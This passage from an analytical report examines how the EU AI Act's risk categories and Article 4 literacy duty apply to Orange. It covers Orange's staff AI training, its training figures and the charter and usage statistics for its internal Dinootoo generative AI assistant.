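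On this reading, Orange's traffic management software would probably not be high-risk. The same goes for Orange's algorithm for grouping mobile antennas by energy consumption, which its researchers estimate could save up to 15% of the energy. It is still a little less certain that switching antennas off at night would avoid the high-risk category. The draft distinguishes the mere availability of a service from physical safety, but the Omnibus, adopted after the draft, makes danger to health or safety the deciding factor. The final guidelines will have to clarify whether a missed emergency call counts as such a danger.

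Some network software may be high-risk because it is used to assess workers. According to Arcep, all the companies that run fibre infrastructure in France use computer vision to check photos of technicians' work, such as whether a cable is labelled correctly, and can charge other operators for the faults it finds. If a company used the results to rate individual technicians, the employment rules could apply, but a network team might see the software as quality control and not think to record that use.

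Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Orange Money, the group's mobile payment service, works with the financial technology company JUMO to offer loans to individuals and small businesses in Africa. Orange does not describe the scoring method in its Yearbook. If an African subsidiary used AI to decide which local customers can borrow, the system would probably be outside the Act, provided that the subsidiary ran it in Africa and nobody used the scores in the EU. The same system would be high-risk if used in France.

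The answer could change if the parent company ran the system from Paris, but just developing the software in France might not be enough. Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the rules for providers when they place a system on the market or put it into service "in the Union". A group inventory would therefore need to record who operates the scoring system, where people use its results and where the borrowers live. Orange's Charter applies in either case, so a list of the systems it covers should be longer than a list of those the Act covers.

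## How Orange trains its staff to use AI

Orange had trained tens of thousands of employees in data and AI before the AI Act's literacy duty began to apply in February 2025. Whether that training meets the duty depends on who took it and what they learned, but Orange has published much more about how many people it trained than about what the training covered.

### What the guidance asks for

The most detailed official guidance is the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025. It sets no threshold for the "sufficient" literacy that Article 4 originally required. A company does not need a certificate, an AI officer or a particular type of course, and it does not have to measure what its employees know. As a minimum, staff should understand what AI is, how it works and which AI their organisation uses. The company should then decide what else each group of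 staff needs to learn, considering whether the company is a provider or deployer, the risks of the system, what staff already know and whom the system affects.

The effort needed to train staff varies a lot. Employees who use ChatGPT to translate or write advertisements should know about risks such as hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. A person who checks a system's decisions needs skills specific to that system, and the European Commission warns that asking staff to read the instructions is often not enough. Even an AI engineer may need to learn about the law.

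Contractors and service providers need the same skills as employees who do the same task. For a telecom operator, this could include agents at an outside call centre who use the operator's AI tools.

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, gives similar advice in *AI literacy*, its guidance on the article as amended in July 2026. It recommends that companies record the content, length and participants of each measure and regularly evaluate whether it worked. It also warns that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if someone is harmed.

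### The courses

Roxane Marsan runs Orange Campus Tech, where employees train in data and AI. In an interview for the *Culture Data study* by the consultancy Micropole, she described three levels of courses. Introductory courses for all employees cover the group's strategy as well as regulatory, ethical and environmental issues. More than 25,000 people took the main one, DataIA Starter, in three years. The next level is for people who use data and AI in their jobs, such as HR and finance managers who want to learn data visualisation. Experts can take specialised courses, and employees who want to change profession can retrain over several months.

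Orange added training in generative AI after it launched Dinootoo, its internal assistant, in September 2023. According to *L'avantage de l'adoption*, an Orange Business brochure for customers, this training consists of webinars, formal courses and mentoring, with separate courses for executives. Orange began with a handful of trainers and now has hundreds. Orange Business found that people need at least five hours of training to use the tool confidently.

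Only one of the courses Orange has described is specifically about the AI Act. Roxane Adle-Aiguier mentioned this e-learning course in early 2025 in Orange's *Data and AI Ethics Council*, but did not say what it contained or who had to take it. Marsan said that Orange needed to prepare employees for the Act's rules on compliance and risk assessment, but did not name a course. In December 2025 Orange also held a webinar on AI literacy for its teams. According to Renaissance Numérique's *AI literacy with Orange* (2025), the webinar was about how AI can support inclusion, which has little to do with a deployer's duties under the Act.

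| Training | Began before the duty applied? | Covers the Act? | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory data and AI courses | Yes | Covers regulatory issues | Not stated |
| Awareness courses on AI and its ethics | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Generative AI courses | Yes | Not stated | No |
| E-learning course on the Act | Began at about the same time | Yes | Not stated |

Orange seems reluctant to make AI training compulsory. In UNLEASH's *Orange Group CHRO* (2025), Vincent Lecerf, the head of human resources, said the company would not impose training on employees "without dialogue with the person". The Commission does not require courses to be compulsory, but the people who volunteer may not be those who most need the training. In Sofrecom's *How generative AI tools are transforming daily work at Orange?* (2024), Philippe Trimborn, an Orange training director, said that better-qualified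 employees were more likely to use generative AI and that some colleagues were very reluctant to interact with a machine. Orange can reach almost everyone with training on other subjects, as Orange Business reports that over 95% of employees have had training in cybersecurity and business ethics.

From December 2027, voluntary courses will not be enough for the people who oversee Annex III systems.

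### How many people Orange has trained

In May 2026, Orange stated on its AI web page that it had trained over 81,000 employees in data and AI, about two-thirds of its current workforce of roughly 123,500. However, Orange's *An innovative approach to learning* gives the same total for 2021 to 2024, so all of this training took place before the literacy duty applied. Orange's *Cloud, AI, cybersecurity* still gave the figure as 81,000 in July 2026. Orange has clearly trained people since 2024, so it has probably not updated the total.

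The two-thirds ratio is only a rough guide. The total probably includes people who have since left, while the workforce has shrunk from the 127,000 in Orange's *2024-2025 Integrated Annual Report*. The total also combines data and AI training, so a finance manager who learned to make better charts may count as trained. Orange does not say how long a course must be to count, or whether contractors are included.

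Orange's figures for AI alone are lower but more recent. In November 2024, Sofrecom, a consulting subsidiary of Orange, reported that more than 35,000 employees had trained in generative AI in less than a year. In October 2025, Lecerf put the number trained on AI at 55,000. If both figures count the same courses, Orange trained about 20,000 more people in eleven months, most of them after the duty began to apply. This increase is better evidence than the larger total that Orange responded to the law, although the spread of generative AI would have given it a reason to train them anyway.

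Orange Business gives a similar figure of 50,000, which its brochure in one place describes as the division's own employees. The division has only about 30,000 employees, according to Swift's *Orange Business*, so the figure must be for the whole group. The brochure also gives a target of training half of Orange's employees in generative AI by the end of 2025. Lecerf's figure of 55,000 was about 43% of the workforce, with less than three months left before that deadline. Orange's later pages repeat the figure of 81,000 but do not say whether the company met the target.

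### Dinootoo and its rules

Orange built Dinootoo because employees had started using ChatGPT for work without any protection for company data. Dinootoo gives them access to several language models, and the models' suppliers are not allowed to keep or reuse what employees type. Orange now also calls the tool Live Intelligence, the name it uses when selling it to other companies.

Employees must follow a charter on responsible use. Orange forbids them to use generative AI to rank applicants' CVs against a job opening, so that it does not accidentally become the provider of a high-risk system. It also does not use AI-generated images in public advertising. Employees may use generative AI to write job advertisements, and HR specialists have built a 14-step assistant for this, according to Orange's *Live Intelligence*. Unlike ranking applicants, writing advertisements is probably not high-risk.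 Recruiters need to understand this distinction, which is not obvious from the software.

Orange relies heavily on employees to follow the rules. Anyone can create an assistant and share it with colleagues without central approval, and employees made more than 20,000 in the first two years. A central team later removes unused or duplicate assistants and checks that the others comply with the charter. Employees can experiment easily, but an assistant that ranked applicants could be in use for some time before anyone noticed.

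The number of people who use Dinootoo has grown quickly, although Orange has changed how it counts them.

| Date | Users since launch | Regular users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Over 10,000 | Not given | Orange |
| November 2024 | Over 50,000 | 10,000–12,000 a week | Sofrecom |
| About September 2025 | Not given | 12,000–15,000 a day; 44,000–48,000 a month | Orange Business |
| May 2026 | Over 86,000 | Not given | Orange |
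| September 2026 | 100,000 | Not given | Orange |

Regular use also rose. By late 2025, the tool had more daily users than it had weekly users a year earlier. Still, only about one employee in ten used it on a given day, and a little over a third in a given month. Orange now says that more than 100,000 people use generative AI "in their day-to-day work", but the same page describes the 100,000 as users since launch, which would include someone who tried the tool once in 2023.

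The number of requests is also hard to compare over time. Orange's May 2026 page gives more than 22 million, apparently since launch, while the September page gives 25.9 million for the previous twelve months.

### The AI Office's repository and Coursera's playbook

The European Commission's AI Office publishes examples of how organisations teach AI literacy in its *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025). It first asked only signatories of the AI Pact for examples, and Orange is a signatory. Orange is not in the first edition, from January, which had 15 entries, or the April edition, which had 28, although its competitors Telefónica and TIM are in both. The collection had grown to more than 40 entries by November 2025, according to the European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *Updated Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025), so Orange may have joined since.

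Orange's absence from the early editions is weak evidence of the quality of its training, because contributing was voluntary and most signatories did not contribute. An entry would not prove compliance either. According to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*, the Commission checks contributions only for minimum standards of transparency and reliability. But the AI Office also asks contributors how they adapt training to people's knowledge and to the context in which they use AI, and how they monitor the training's effect, and Orange's answers to those questions would have been more informative than its totals.

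Coursera, which sells online courses, lists Orange as an example alongside Microsoft and Schneider Electric on the page advertising its playbook on Article 4, *Navigating the EU AI Act*. It quotes Émilie Sirvent-Hien, who leads Orange's work on responsible AI, calling literacy "a fundamental pillar of our overall AI governance framework". This suggests that Orange connects its training with its oversight of AI, but the page gives no results, and Coursera has an interest in presenting training as the way to comply.

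### Attendance and understanding

Orange's approach is probably good for most employees. Employees with a convenient, approved assistant have less reason to paste customer data into an outside chatbot. The Commission asks mainly that people who write or translate with such a tool know its specific risks, and a five-hour course is long enough to cover them. Marsan also said that training in 2025 should develop employees' critical thinking about bias and hallucinations. Training only specialists would have left most of these everyday uses unsupervised.

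Someone who writes good prompts may still be unable to oversee a different AI system. Polytechnique Insights reports that Orange processes over two million job applications a year with AI systems built with Google Cloud. If the software scores applicants, a recruiter needs to know what the score is based on, which applicants it tends to misjudge and when to overrule it. A network engineer who relies on traffic forecasts needs to know when those forecasts are likely to fail, for example during a storm unlike any in the training data. The AI Act's literacy duty covers both employees. Neither Orange's training total nor the number of Dinootoo users shows whether such employees have learned this.

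Better evidence would start with a list of the roles that use or oversee each system, the training each role requires and the share of people who have completed it. A completion rate of 95% among recruiters would be more informative than one of 66% for the whole group. Orange could also test people before and after a course. A practical exercise would be better still for people who oversee decisions. For example, Orange could give recruiters applications that include some with wrong scores and count how many they correct. Repeating the exercise after a major software update would show whether their knowledge was still current.

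Few companies publish anything like this. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reviewed the early repository in *How do organizations ensure control over AI?* and found that companies most often tracked satisfaction and how many people completed a course. Marsan likewise mentioned satisfaction scores as a sign of which courses work best. The Italian insurer Generali goes further, assessing employees before admitting them to intermediate and advanced courses and measuring how much their skills improve, according to its entry in the January edition. But its published results are mostly about careers, such as the 40% of participants whose role changed afterwards.

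In August 2026, the think tank Interface reported in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* that it had found no published evidence that any public or private literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. The law does not oblige Orange to produce such evidence, but the company would have good reason to keep some, because the Commission considers penalties more likely when an incident results from a lack of training.
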